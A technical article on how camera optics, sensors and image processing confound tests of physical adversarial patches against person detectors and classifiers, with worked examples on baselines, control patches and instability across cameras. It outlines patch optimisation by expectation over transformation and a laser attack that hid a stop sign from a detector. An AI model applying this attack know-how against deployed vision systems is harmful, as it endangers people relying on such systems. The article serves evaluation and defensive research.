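# How cameras and their image processing affect tests of physical adversarial attacks

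## How a camera turns a scene into the image a model sees

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a scene, such as a printed patch or projected light, designed to make a vision model err on a photograph of it. The model receives only the camera's image, and different cameras produce different images of the same scene. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scene with six cameras. A patch hid the person carrying it from the detector on one camera but failed on the other five, while the detector's results for people without a patch stayed fairly stable across cameras.

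A researcher with only that one camera would have reported that the attack worked, while a researcher with any of the others would have reported that it was ineffective. Both would probably have attributed the result to the patch or the model. The camera in such a test is a confound, a factor that changes along with the one under study, so that an observer can mistake its effect for the other's. If a laboratory photographs last year's patch with an old phone and this year's patch with a new one, some or all of any improvement may come from the change of phone.

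### Patches and success rates

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, separate physical attacks from digital ones by the moment at which the attacker intervenes. A digital attacker edits pixel values after the camera has finished. A physical attacker changes what is in front of the camera and has to accept whatever the camera makes of it. (A few physical attacks alter the camera instead, for instance with a translucent sticker on the lens.)

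An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern optimised to cause errors wherever it appears in the image. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, trace the idea to a 2017 patch by Brown and colleagues that made a classifier report a toaster whatever else was in view. To make a patch, the attacker pastes a trial pattern into images, computes how a small change to each of its pixels would alter the model's output, adjusts the pattern accordingly and repeats. Wang and colleagues write the pasting step as

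$$x_{adv} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot p$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ the pattern, and $M$ a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. There is no camera in this formula. The pattern's pixel values go into the image exactly as the attacker chose them.

Attacks are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of a model's correct predictions that become wrong under attack. Wei, Tang and colleagues define it this way for labels. Wei, Wang and colleagues compute much the same thing from totals, as $1 - TP'/TP$, where $TP$ and $TP'$ are the numbers of correct detections without and with the patch. Wang and colleagues instead divide successful attacks by all adversarial examples, whether or not the model was right without the attack.

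The choice of denominator for the attack success rate (ASR) matters more than usual when a test compares cameras. In an invented example, two cameras photograph the same 100 scenes. Without the patch, the model is right on 90 scenes with the good camera and 60 with the poor one. The patch overturns 45 and 30 of those correct answers, respectively, so the ASR is 50% for both cameras if the denominator is the number of scenes the model got right without the patch. If a tester instead divides by all 100 scenes and counts every wrong answer on a patched scene as a success, the figures become 55% and 70%, assuming the scenes already wrong stay wrong. The patch then looks stronger with the poor camera only because that camera caused more errors without the patch.

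### From design to object, and from object to image

A physical attack starts as digital data, is made into a real object, and becomes digital data again when a camera captures it. Wang and colleagues call this process "virtual-to-real-to-virtual", and both conversions lose information.

A digital design loses fidelity when it is made into a physical object. A low-resolution printer drops detail, and paper and silk hold ink differently. Attackers have worked on reducing these losses for years, commonly by adding a non-printability score to the optimisation, which penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

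The losses between physical object and digital image come from the camera and the conditions in which it works: light, weather, distance and viewing angle. All of the camera's effects on a test arise at this step. Wei, Wang and colleagues argue that designers of patches against person detectors had neglected it, and that this made published attacks unstable and hard to reproduce. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) had similarly criticized physical attack methods in general for typically assuming that the camera leaves the pattern unaltered.

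That is a little unfair to one widely used technique. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, optimises an attack for its average effect over randomly sampled changes such as rotation, scale and brightness. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\,L\big(f(t(x_{adv})),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the right answer, $L$ a measure of how wrong the model is, and $t$ a transformation drawn at random from a set $T$. With this method Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from many angles. But the averaging covers only what the attacker put into $T$. The list that Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, give as common practice runs to rotation, scaling, translation, perspective and brightness, which is mostly geometry. A patch optimised over that set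 has had no practice, so to speak, against a noise filter or an unfamiliar colour conversion.

Even simulated geometry can give misleading results. Yuan and Zhang compared photographs of physical patches with a simulation that warps a flat patch and pastes it into the image. For close, oblique views, the simulation could predict high success where the real patch almost never worked.

It is harder to say how much the camera explains such gaps. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that the performance of physical attacks "tends to be erratic" and suggests imaging losses and ambient lighting as likely factors, but does not measure their effects. Few researchers have studied the processing inside the camera. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers on the image pipelines of autonomous vehicles. They placed five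 in the layer that turns sensor data into finished images, and found none that explicitly targeted the processing on the sensor chip. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review that also covers tracking and infrared cameras, concludes that researchers should analyse the surveillance pipeline rather than the isolated model.

### From the lens to the RAW image

Light from the scene first passes through the lens, which focuses it on the sensor. No lens focuses perfectly, so a single point of light arrives as a small blur, called the point spread function, whose shape varies across the frame. The corners of the frame also receive less light than the centre. The aperture limits how much light gets through, and the shutter limits how long the light reaches the sensor.

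The light next passes through the colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters with one over each pixel. The camera needs these filters to record colour because the pixels respond to light of any colour. In the usual Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block of pixels has one red filter, one blue and two green. Car cameras often use variants with clear filters in place of some coloured ones, according to Kühr and colleagues. The exact shades of red, green and blue depend on the make and model of sensor, so two inks that give nearly equal readings on one camera can give different readings on another.

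Beneath the filters, each pixel converts photons into electrons and collects them in a well. The sensor amplifies the charge, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it into a whole number. A phone's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, with pixels about 1.5 microns wide or less, while a full-size camera's measures 36 by 24 millimetres, with pixels about 4 microns wide (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). The phone's smaller wells fill sooner, and its sensor typically distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness (10 bits), compared with between 4,096 and 16,384 (12 to 14 bits) for the larger camera.

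The result is the RAW image: the sensor's readings before most processing, normally with one colour value per pixel. Zhang and colleagues model a single RAW reading as

$$I_W(x,y) = b + n_q + \kappa \cdot \min\Big(e_s,\; n_d + n_I + \sum_{\lambda} e(x,y,\lambda)\Big)$$

The sum is the number of electrons that light produces at position $(x,y)$ across all wavelengths $\lambda$. The model adds two kinds of stray electrons to it: $n_d$, dark noise, which does not depend on the light, and $n_I$, dark current, which depends on the sensor's temperature. The minimum is there because the well holds at most $e_s$ electrons. The gain $\kappa$ converts electrons into brightness levels, $n_q$ is the small error from rounding to a whole number, and $b$ is the black level, the reading in complete darkness. Part of the black level is a fixed pedestal. According to the *Camera Tuning Guide* for libcamera,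 an open-source camera library, the sensor adds this pedestal so that noise around zero does not produce negative values, which it would have to cut off.

Here is one pixel with invented numbers. The sensor has 10 bits, so readings run from 0 to 1,023. Let $b = 64$, $\kappa = 0.15$ levels per electron and $e_s = 6{,}000$ electrons. A dark cell of a printed pattern sends enough light to produce 2,000 electrons, and the noise terms come to $n_d = 4$ and $n_I = 6$. The total of 2,010 is well below the limit, so

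$$I_W = 64 + 0.15 \times 2{,}010 + n_q = 365.5 + n_q$$

and rounding up ($n_q = 0.5$) gives 366. A neighbouring pixel, on a cell that reflects 20% more light, collects 2,400 electrons and by the same arithmetic reads 426. The two cells differ by 60 levels.

If the sun comes out and the scene gets four times as much light, with no change in the camera's settings, light from the two cells produces 8,000 and 9,600 electrons. Each pixel's well holds only 6,000, so both pixels read $64 + 0.15 \times 6{,}000 = 964$, an effect called clipping. The brighter cell still reflects 20% more light than the darker one, but the file doesn't record the difference, and later processing can't recover it from that exposure.

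The equation omits a second limit that matters in dim scenes, the converter's maximum reading of 1,023. If the camera doubles the gain to 0.30, the converter reaches that maximum at about 3,200 electrons, so the pixel clips when its well is only a little more than half full.

Faint differences can also disappear in the dark parts of an image, because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 2,000 electrons on average varies by about 45 (the square root of 2,000) from one exposure to the next. A cell 2% brighter than its neighbour yields 40 extra electrons per pixel, which is less than that variation. If the cell covers 100 pixels, their average varies by about 4.5 electrons, and the difference is easy to measure. Noise therefore hides small cells more easily than large ones of the same contrast.

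Many sensors process the readings before sending them off the chip. Kühr and colleagues list correction of defective pixels, cropping, tone mapping and simple denoising among the possible steps, which vary by manufacturer. Sensors for cars often also combine several measurements of the same scene to cover a wider range of brightness. A RAW file is therefore the earliest version of the image that a tester can normally get, and it may already have been processed in ways that nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect.

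### From the RAW image to the model's input

An image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware or software that turns a RAW image into the finished colour image. The table follows the order Delbracio and colleagues give for a typical camera.

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Black level and defective pixels | Subtracts the reading in darkness, rescales the values, and fills in faulty pixels from their neighbours. |
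| Lens shading correction | Brightens the edges of the frame, where the lens delivers less light. |
| Demosaicing | Estimates the two colour values that the sensor did not record at each pixel. |
| White balance | Divides each colour channel by an estimate of the light's own colour, so that grey objects come out grey. |
| Colour conversion and styling | Translates the sensor's colours into a standard colour space, then shifts them towards the look the manufacturer wants. |
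| Tone mapping | Compresses the sensor's wide range of brightness into the narrower range of the output image. |
| Noise reduction and sharpening | Smooths random variation between pixels and strengthens edges. |
| Output conversion | Converts to the colours a screen can show and applies a gamma curve, which spaces brightness levels roughly as the eye perceives them. |

The order of the processing steps varies. libcamera's diagram puts white balance before lens shading correction, and some processors reduce noise before styling the colours, or both before and after. Most of the algorithms are proprietary. Zhang and colleagues add that a hardware ISP is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot directly compute how a change to the pattern would change the output. Some attackers therefore train a neural network, called a differentiable proxy, to approximate the ISP.

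Two manufacturers can use the same ISP chip and get different pictures, because each tunes the settings to its own taste. Delbracio and colleagues describe groups of "golden eye" experts who adjust the colour tables by judgement. They also describe manufacturers who sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America, so a camera's name does not fully identify its processing.

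The two pixels from the worked example show how a few of these stages change a difference in brightness. Subtracting the black level and dividing by the usable range of 900 turns 366 and 426 into about 0.336 and 0.402. If the ISP then applies only a gamma curve with the common exponent of 1/2.2 and stores the result in 8 bits, on a scale from 0 to 255, the pixels become 155 and 169. The gap has shrunk from 60 levels to 14, and a different tone curve would have produced a different gap. Demosaicing also fills in the other two colours of each pixel from its neighbours, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates.

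Phones complicate this by taking several pictures for each photo. The HDR+ method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones captures a burst of deliberately underexposed frames, aligns between two and eight of them, and merges them before demosaicing. The RAW equation then applies to each frame separately, and the final image also depends on how well the frames are aligned. If the person wearing a patch moves during the burst, the alignment must also correct for that movement.

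After the ISP, the camera normally compresses the picture, most often as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding mostly fine detail that viewers rarely miss. Finally, software, often outside the camera, shrinks the photograph to fit the vision model, which usually takes an image of fixed size. If the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the model's input is 500, each input pixel covers an eight-by-eight block of the photograph's pixels, and a patch that spanned 400 pixels now spans 50. If the software averages each block, a checkerboard with cells four pixels wide becomes plain grey.

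### How the scene sets the exposure, focus and white balance

So far the settings have been constants. In an ordinary camera they depend on the scene, and the patch is part of the scene.

In automatic exposure, the camera takes a frame, measures its brightness, and adjusts the exposure time or gain for later frames, repeating this until the brightness settles. The measurement may use, for example, the average brightness and the spread between the darkest and brightest parts. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so they can adjust only exposure time and gain. Some systems also measure chosen regions of the frame separately, and Raspberry Pi's *Camera Algorithm and Tuning Guide* (2025) covers this region-based metering. Android's camera documentation describes a metering sequence before a high-quality capture and a control that locks exposure at its current values. Testers who set exposure manually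 still have to wait for the settings to take effect, because a change may take several frames to become visible, according to the documentation for QNX, an operating system for embedded devices.

To autofocus, the camera moves the lens through a range of positions, compares how sharp the picture is at each, and keeps the sharpest. Android lets an application choose which regions of the view count in that comparison. The camera may well focus on a flat patch with strong edges, leaving a person standing a metre behind it slightly blurred.

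To set the white balance, most cameras estimate the colour of the light from the picture itself. libcamera's default method is the grey-world model, which assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey and scales the channels until they do. Suppose a scene's red, green and blue channels all average 0.40, and then someone walks in wearing a large, reddish patch that raises the red average to 0.48. The algorithm treats the excess as the effect of reddish light and multiplies the red channel by 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83. Everything in the frame loses a sixth of its red, including the patch, the wearer's face and the white wall behind, which takes on a cyan tint. More elaborate methods make this mistake less often, but an object in the scene can affect any method that estimates the light from the picture.

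Automatic camera settings can confound a test even when it uses only one camera. If a tester photographs a person with and without a patch, adding the patch can also change the exposure, focus and colour of the whole frame, so the two photographs differ in more than the patch. A blank or random patch of similar size and average colour is a better control than no patch. It will not reproduce every effect, since autofocus, for example, responds to edges, so locking the settings is safer where the camera allows it.

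### Why a pattern might be more fragile than a person

There are reasons to expect that a difference between cameras will interfere less with the recognition of people than with an adversarial patch, even though every object in the scene goes through the same pipeline.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the images in ordinary datasets come from many different cameras and processors. Training a detector on these images favours features of people that survive this variety, such as the outline of a head and shoulders. The patch's maker optimised it without that variety, using pixel values and perhaps some rotation and dimming, so the procedure could exploit any detail that changed the model's output, however small or exact in colour.

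The other reason is that engineers tune cameras to make photographs that people like. Noise reduction can blur fine texture and colour styling deliberately shifts hues, but a buyer is unlikely to object to either. Changes that a viewer would overlook may still affect a model. Yuan and Zhang found that they had to preserve patches inserted into reconstructed scenes far more exactly than visual realism requires, because small changes in colour or boundary alignment can alter the model's behaviour.

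The hypothesis is that, for the same model and scene, changing the camera or processing will reverse the model's answer more often for an optimised pattern than for an ordinary object, because the pattern depends on fine detail and exact colour that the pipeline was not designed to preserve.

Camera processing may not weaken physical attacks, or may weaken only some patterns. Attackers know roughly what processing can do to a pattern. They make physical patterns much stronger than digital ones, and many add a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours larger and smoother shapes. A noise filter may remove little from a big patch in bold colours. Even weak patterns sometimes survive. Wei, Tang and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed images with restricted changes to their pixels, photographed the prints with a mobile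 phone, and still fooled a classifier. Processing might even strengthen an attack by sharpening the image or adding contrast.

An uneven result like the one on six cameras could also come from the detection threshold. A detector usually converts an internal score into a confidence between 0 and 1 and reports a person only above some threshold, say 0.5. Suppose an unpatched person has a confidence of 0.90, and a partly effective patch lowers this to 0.55. A new camera then lowers the internal score by the same amount in both cases. With the usual conversion, a shift that takes 0.90 to 0.80 takes 0.55 to 0.35, so the detector still reports the unpatched person but misses the patched one. This can happen even if the patch contains no delicate detail for the camera to destroy, because the patch has brought the person close enough to the threshold for a small disturbance to change the result.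 Counts of hits and misses cannot distinguish this effect from real fragility, but internal scores that vary more between cameras for the patched person than for the unpatched one would be evidence of real fragility.

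## Choosing the cameras and measuring how much they vary without an attack

The cameras a test needs depend on whether the tester wants to claim that the attack works on one specific camera, on one kind of camera, or on any camera.

A claim about one particular camera requires testing only that camera, and such a claim is enough for someone checking an installed system. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that phones sold as the same model can contain different image signal processors, and a firmware update can change how a phone processes its pictures. The tester should therefore record the individual unit, its firmware version and its settings, and avoid updates until the test is finished.

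Researchers sometimes test with one camera without noticing that this limits their conclusion to that camera. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches for five objects and photographed the printed versions with a ZED2i stereo camera, which they had also used in making the patches. Two detectors reported the objects with an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the patch printed. Biton and colleagues conclude that digitally made patches are ineffective in the physical world for both detectors, both attack methods and all five objects. They took all the photographs with one camera, so they should limit this conclusion to the ZED2i.

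Supporting a claim about a kind of camera, such as dashboard cameras, requires testing several models from different manufacturers. Five models that share a sensor and an ISP are closer to a sample of one camera than of five. Including two units of the same model also helps show how much individual cameras vary.

Testing a sample of cameras cannot prove that an attack works on every camera, though one clear failure is enough to disprove that claim. A paper can more realistically report a separate result for each main kind of camera. A small sample can easily miss failures. For example, an attack that fails on one camera in five still has a 51% chance (0.8³) of working on all three cameras in a random sample.

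Negative results have the same limits. An attacker needs only one vulnerable camera, so a company that wants to call its detector safe has to test it on the full range of cameras its customers will use.

### How the main kinds of camera differ

The table gives typical features, but individual models differ. "Automotive" here means a camera built into a car for driver assistance or self-driving, while a dashboard camera is a recorder that the owner buys separately.

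| Kind | Colour filter | Focus | Dynamic range | RAW images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Bayer or a close variant | Automatic | Widened by merging frames | On some models |
| Webcam | Bayer | Fixed or automatic | Usually narrow | Rarely |
| Surveillance | Bayer, often with a black-and-white infrared mode at night | Usually set at installation | Often has a wide-range mode | Rarely; normally compressed video |
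| Dashboard | Bayer | Fixed | Varies widely | Rarely; normally compressed video |
| Automotive | Often a variant with clear pixels | Usually fixed | Wide, by sensor design | Usually needs development hardware |

The colour filter determines which differences in a pattern the camera can record. In RCCC, a variant for cars, each block of four pixels has one red filter and three clear ones, so the sensor measures red light and total light. Suppose two inks reflect the same amount of red and the same total, but one reflects more green and the other more blue. A Bayer sensor gives different readings for the two inks, while an RCCC sensor gives nearly the same readings for both. A patch that depends on that contrast could work on every phone in the laboratory but fail on the car. Kühr and colleagues examined 42 security papers and found no attack or defence that took the colour filter into account.

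RAW images let a tester see whether the pattern disappeared before or during the main processing. Only two of the five phones that Cidon and colleagues tested could save RAW files. Some webcams offer "uncompressed" video, but it's no substitute for RAW because the ISP has normally processed it already.

Kühr and colleagues complain that researchers test attacks on autonomous vehicles with the wrong equipment. Their 2024 survey covers 77 papers, 42 on security and 35 on robustness to ordinary disturbances. They list 13 studies that used phone cameras, eight that used professional or semi-professional cameras (one study is in both groups), and another 15 that relied on existing datasets or simulations. The cameras vary greatly. An iPhone 8 Plus used in one study has a sensor of 32 square millimetres, while a Canon camera used in another has one of 332. Some of the cameras also have optical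 zoom, which is uncommon in car cameras.

I would not extend the complaint to every phone test, since a phone is the right camera for a claim about phones.

 For claims about cars, though, it is fair, because the colour filter, dynamic range and processing can all differ from those of the target.

Kühr and colleagues also built PICT, an open testbed, from a Raspberry Pi computer and its wide-angle camera module for about $70. It saves each exposure as a RAW file before the ISP processes it and as a JPEG afterward, so differences between the two files cannot come from a change in the scene.

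In a demonstration, they placed a stop sign ten metres from the camera and shone the laser of a commercial rangefinder into the lens from just below the sign. The detector had reported the sign with a score of 0.9996 before the attack but missed it during the attack. When they switched on the camera's high dynamic range (HDR) mode, which extends the range of brightness it can record, the detector found the sign again with a score of 0.9895. The laser also made the detector report a building as a train with a score of 0.9923, and HDR only lowered that score to 0.9672.

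The testbed is a compromise by its makers' own standard. Its camera module has an HDR mode and a wide view, like many car cameras, but it uses an ordinary Bayer filter. The standard interface lets researchers attach other cameras.

*CATI* (Kühr, Mittmann and colleagues, 2025) supplies trained automotive models in an open framework, because researchers often evaluate camera attacks on general-purpose models that no car would use. According to *M.Sc. Michael Kühr*, the lead author's page at the Technical University of Munich, a retitled version of the survey, now covering 92 papers, appeared at a security conference in 2026. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes an attack that uses pulsed light to exploit how cameras merge frames for HDR, and comes with code for a test framework called HDR-Lab.

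### Repeated frames from one camera

Before comparing cameras, a tester needs to know how much photographs from one camera differ when nothing in the scene changes. The difference can be enough to change a model's prediction. Cidon and colleagues took two pictures of a water bottle a second or so apart with a Samsung Galaxy S10, without touching the phone. The pictures looked identical, but a classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". If someone had put an ineffective sticker on the bottle between the two shots, it would have seemed to cause the change in label.

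Biton and colleagues measured such differences in pixels. With each of three cameras, they took four pictures of an unchanging laboratory scene at 30-second intervals and compared each picture with the one before. (The main subject of their paper is a method of designing patches with a projector, but the projector was off for this measurement.)

| Camera | Pixels that changed ($L_0$) | Overall difference ($L_2$) | Largest single difference ($L_\infty$) |
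|---|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 89–90% | 9,844–10,371 | 45–87 |
| iPhone 16 | 68–79% | 4,075–5,970 | 33–78 |
| YI dashboard camera | 71–72% | 9,439–10,340 | 88–125 |

On average, 78% of pixels changed. This count treats a change of one brightness level out of 255 the same as a change from black to white, so the random arrival of photons is enough to produce a figure this high. In the previous section's worked example, the random variation of about 45 electrons becomes about 1.6 levels in the finished image. With that much noise and no noise reduction, roughly 80% of pixel values would differ between two frames, though nobody looking at the pictures would notice. Biton and colleagues attribute the changes to external environmental factors, but a perfectly constant environment could give a similar count.

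The $L_2$ norm does take the size of each change into account. It is the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_j - b_j)^2}$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the $j$-th values in the two pictures and $n$ is the number of values. The trouble is that the sum grows with $n$. Suppose two cameras are equally noisy, with a typical difference of 4 levels between frames. A full-HD colour image (1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three values each) then gives an $L_2$ of about 10,000, and a 12-megapixel image gives 24,000. To compare cameras, a tester should divide by $\sqrt{n}$, which returns 4 in both cases.

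The largest single difference also tends to grow with resolution, because more pixels mean more chances of an extreme value. It can come from one pixel on a sharp edge after a tiny vibration. The ranking of the cameras also depends on the norm. The dashboard camera had a lower average share of changed pixels than the iPhone but much larger single differences. One possible reason is compression, which can leave flat areas identical from frame to frame while changing edges substantially.

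Pixel differences help find faults, such as a flickering lamp, but variation in the model's output is more relevant to an attack test. To measure it, the tester can take, say, 20 frames of each scene, run them through the model, and record how often the answer changes and how much the confidence varies.

Two public datasets already contain repeated frames. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) made the first, ImageNet-ES, by photographing 2,000 images from a standard dataset with the lights on and off (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*). They took five shots of each scene with automatic exposure, and more with fixed combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The second, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*). The first shows its images on a monitor, which emits light, while the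 second uses prints under six lighting conditions (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025). Prints are closer to most physical patches, because the brightness of a printed patch depends on the light falling on it.

### The same scenes through different cameras

Cidon and colleagues ran the classic measurement across cameras in 2020. They mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and three cheaper phones from LG, HTC and Motorola in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed every picture as it appeared. They repeated this from five angles and ran the resulting 68,125 photographs through the same copy of MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones. They checked by hand whether each answer was right.

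Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. Invented predictions for five scenes show why phones with similar accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable.

| Object | Camera A | Camera B | Camera C | Unstable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | backpack | backpack | backpack | No |
| Purse | purse | purse | **backpack** | Yes |
| Wine bottle | wine bottle | **beer bottle** | wine bottle | Yes |
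| Water bottle | **bubble** | water bottle | water bottle | Yes |
| Beer bottle | **pillow** | **wine bottle** | **lamp** | No |

Wrong answers are in bold. The model is right on three out of five scenes (60%) with each camera. But for three of the five scenes, whether it is right depends on the camera.

Cidon and colleagues call this instability: the share of scenes that at least one camera's photograph gets classified correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. For $N$ scenes and $K$ cameras, let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model is right on scene $i$ with camera $k$, and 0 otherwise. Then

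$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{\, i : 0 < \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik} < K \,\Big\}$$

where # means "the number of". The invented table gives 3/5, or 60%. The beer bottle does not count, although the three wrong labels differ, because there is no clear way to say which wrong label is worse.

On the real phones, instability was 14 to 17%. Repeated photographs from a single phone also led to inconsistent answers, but much less often. The differences seem to come from how the phones produce the picture rather than how they run the model. When Cidon and colleagues ran identical stored files on five phones, only 0.64% of answers differed, and they traced those differences to how the phones decoded JPEGs. Their further experiments suggested that compression and the ISP are large sources of instability.

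Instability can make an ineffective patch look like a successful attack. Suppose a tester uses camera A to photograph the five invented scenes without a patch and camera B to photograph them with one, and the patch has no effect. The model identifies the backpack, purse and wine bottle correctly in camera A's photos, but gets the wine bottle wrong in camera B's. The ASR is 33% because one of the three correct answers became wrong. The model also gets the water bottle wrong with camera A and right with camera B, but this doesn't lower the ASR, which counts only changes from right to wrong.

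Instability figures from studies with different numbers of cameras, such as two phones and five, are not comparable. Each new camera is another chance for a different answer, so adding one can raise instability but never lower it. Instability is also at least as large as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst cameras. If that gap is five percentage points, at least 5% of scenes are unstable.

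Another problem arises if the tester takes only one photograph per camera. Some of the apparent disagreement between cameras is then just variation between frames. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is right on a scene with camera A, and $q$ the probability with camera B. Assuming independent frames, two frames from A give different results (one right, one wrong) with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two from B with probability $2q(1-q)$. One frame from each gives different results with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average for a single camera from the figure for two cameras leaves

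$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If $p = q = 0.5$, frames from different cameras differ half the time, but so do frames from the same camera, so the excess is zero. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, frames from different cameras differ 42% of the time and frames from the same camera 33% on average. The excess of 9 percentage points comes from the choice of camera. A tester can estimate this excess by averaging over scenes, provided there are at least two frames from each camera.

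On many real scenes, the model seems about as likely to be wrong as right. Cidon and colleagues found that for most unstable images, the model's confidence was low and about the same whether it was right or wrong. For a smaller group of images, its confidence was high on one phone and low on another. Because a partly effective patch can turn an easy scene into a borderline one, a baseline of only easy scenes will understate how much results with a patch vary by chance.

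The phones and the classifier in that experiment are now old, and the pictures were shown on a screen. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures for larger models in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. They reprinted 20 images from ImageNet-ES Diverse and photographed them with a Sony mirrorless camera at five light levels. They kept the camera, lens and lights the same but changed the print size and the zoom. The table shows average accuracy over 12 model configurations, with automatic exposure.

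| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% |
| Same images in ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% |

Print size and framing alone changed accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues designed the set-up with the small print and wide view to resemble the original benchmark, yet accuracy was still 25 points higher than on the original photographs. The possible causes they suggest are the quality of the prints, the part of the frame that the camera used to set its exposure, the lighting, and the camera and lens. Their experiment does not separate these, so the camera's share of the gap is unknown. Stronger models also showed a gap. The best one, a large version of DINOv2, got 89% on the new photographs and 53% on the originals.

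Changing the set-up also reversed the ranking of two methods. On the original photographs, Lens, a system that chooses the exposure using the model's confidence, beat ordinary automatic exposure by 49.0% to 28.4%. In all four new set-ups, automatic exposure was slightly ahead. The ranking of two patches could presumably reverse in the same way.

These newer studies vary the surroundings and settings more than the camera, so they do not replace the comparison across phones. But they show that a baseline is valid only for the setup in which the tester measured it. So the photographs without an attack should match those with one in distance, framing and lighting.

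### What to photograph beside every attack

Every camera in a test should photograph each scene with no patch, a plain patch, a random patch and the adversarial patch.

The denominator of the ASR is the number of scenes the model gets right in photographs without a patch. The tester should take two sets of these photographs. The share of correct answers in the first set that change in the second is the false success rate, since neither set contains an attack.

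The plain patch has the same size, material and position as the adversarial patch, but is a single colour, the average of the adversarial patch's colours. Both patches cover the same part of the person or object, so if the plain one causes the model to fail as often, the adversarial pattern has no additional effect.

The random patch adds edges and texture, which can affect focus, sharpening and compression, and may interfere with the model's predictions. A good way to make one is to cut the adversarial design into blocks and shuffle them, which keeps the same inks in the same proportions. The blocks should be about as large as the main shapes in the design. If the tester shuffles single pixels, the camera may blur the result into an even grey, which makes the patch a second plain one. Several shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle may have an unusually strong or weak effect.

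In an invented test, the model answers correctly on 100 unpatched scenes with each of two cameras. The table shows how many of those answers become wrong.

| Condition | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, photographed again | 3 | 4 |
| Plain patch | 8 | 22 |
| Random patch | 12 | 38 |
| Adversarial patch | 50 | 55 |

The attack's ASR is slightly higher on camera B (55%) than on camera A (50%). But a random patch already overturns 38 answers on B, so the adversarial design adds only 17 there, compared with 38 on A. The tester should report both the ASR and the difference from the random patch. The ASR of 55% matters to somebody who relies on camera B, while the difference is better evidence of whether the optimised pattern survived the camera.

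If the tester takes all the unpatched pictures in the morning and all the patched ones in the afternoon, any change in daylight or sensor temperature could be mistaken for an effect of the patch. Shuffling the order of the four conditions within each scene spreads such changes across all four.

Small effects are hard to interpret without these controls. In results from Biton and colleagues, a printed patch lowered one detector's confidence for a cup from 0.97 to 0.58 but raised its confidence for a potted plant from 0.81 to 0.87. The rise could be ordinary variation between frames, a change in exposure, or an effect of having any sticker on the pot. Repeated frames would show whether a rise of 0.06 is within the camera's normal variation, and a plain sticker would show whether the patch's pattern contributed to the rise.

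## Resolution, lens blur and focus

The same printed patch can span hundreds of pixels in one test and fewer than ten in another. For a patch near the centre of the frame and square to the camera, the number of pixels across it is

$$n = \frac{W s}{2 D \tan(\theta/2)}$$

where $W$ is the width of the image in pixels, $s$ the width of the patch, $D$ its distance, and $\theta$ the camera's horizontal field of view. The denominator is the width of the scene that fits in the frame at that distance.

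Software usually shrinks the whole frame to fit the model, which cancels most of the difference in resolution between cameras. For example, at 10 metres, a camera with a 70-degree field of view captures a scene 14 metres wide, so a patch 40 cm wide takes up 2.9% of the frame's width. That is 55 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide and 115 in one 4,032 pixels wide, but after either frame is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the patch is 18 pixels wide.

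It does not cancel a difference in field of view, as the table shows for the same patch at the same distance. (The figures ignore lens distortion, which can be large at 110 degrees.)

| Field of view | 1,920-pixel frame | 4,032-pixel frame | After resizing to 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 106 | 222 | 35 |
| 70° | 55 | 115 | 18 |
| 110° | 27 | 56 | 9 |

Manufacturers often quote the diagonal field of view, which is larger than the horizontal one, and many phones crop the picture when they record video. It is safer to measure the field of view in the mode the test will use, by photographing a tape measure on a wall at a known distance.

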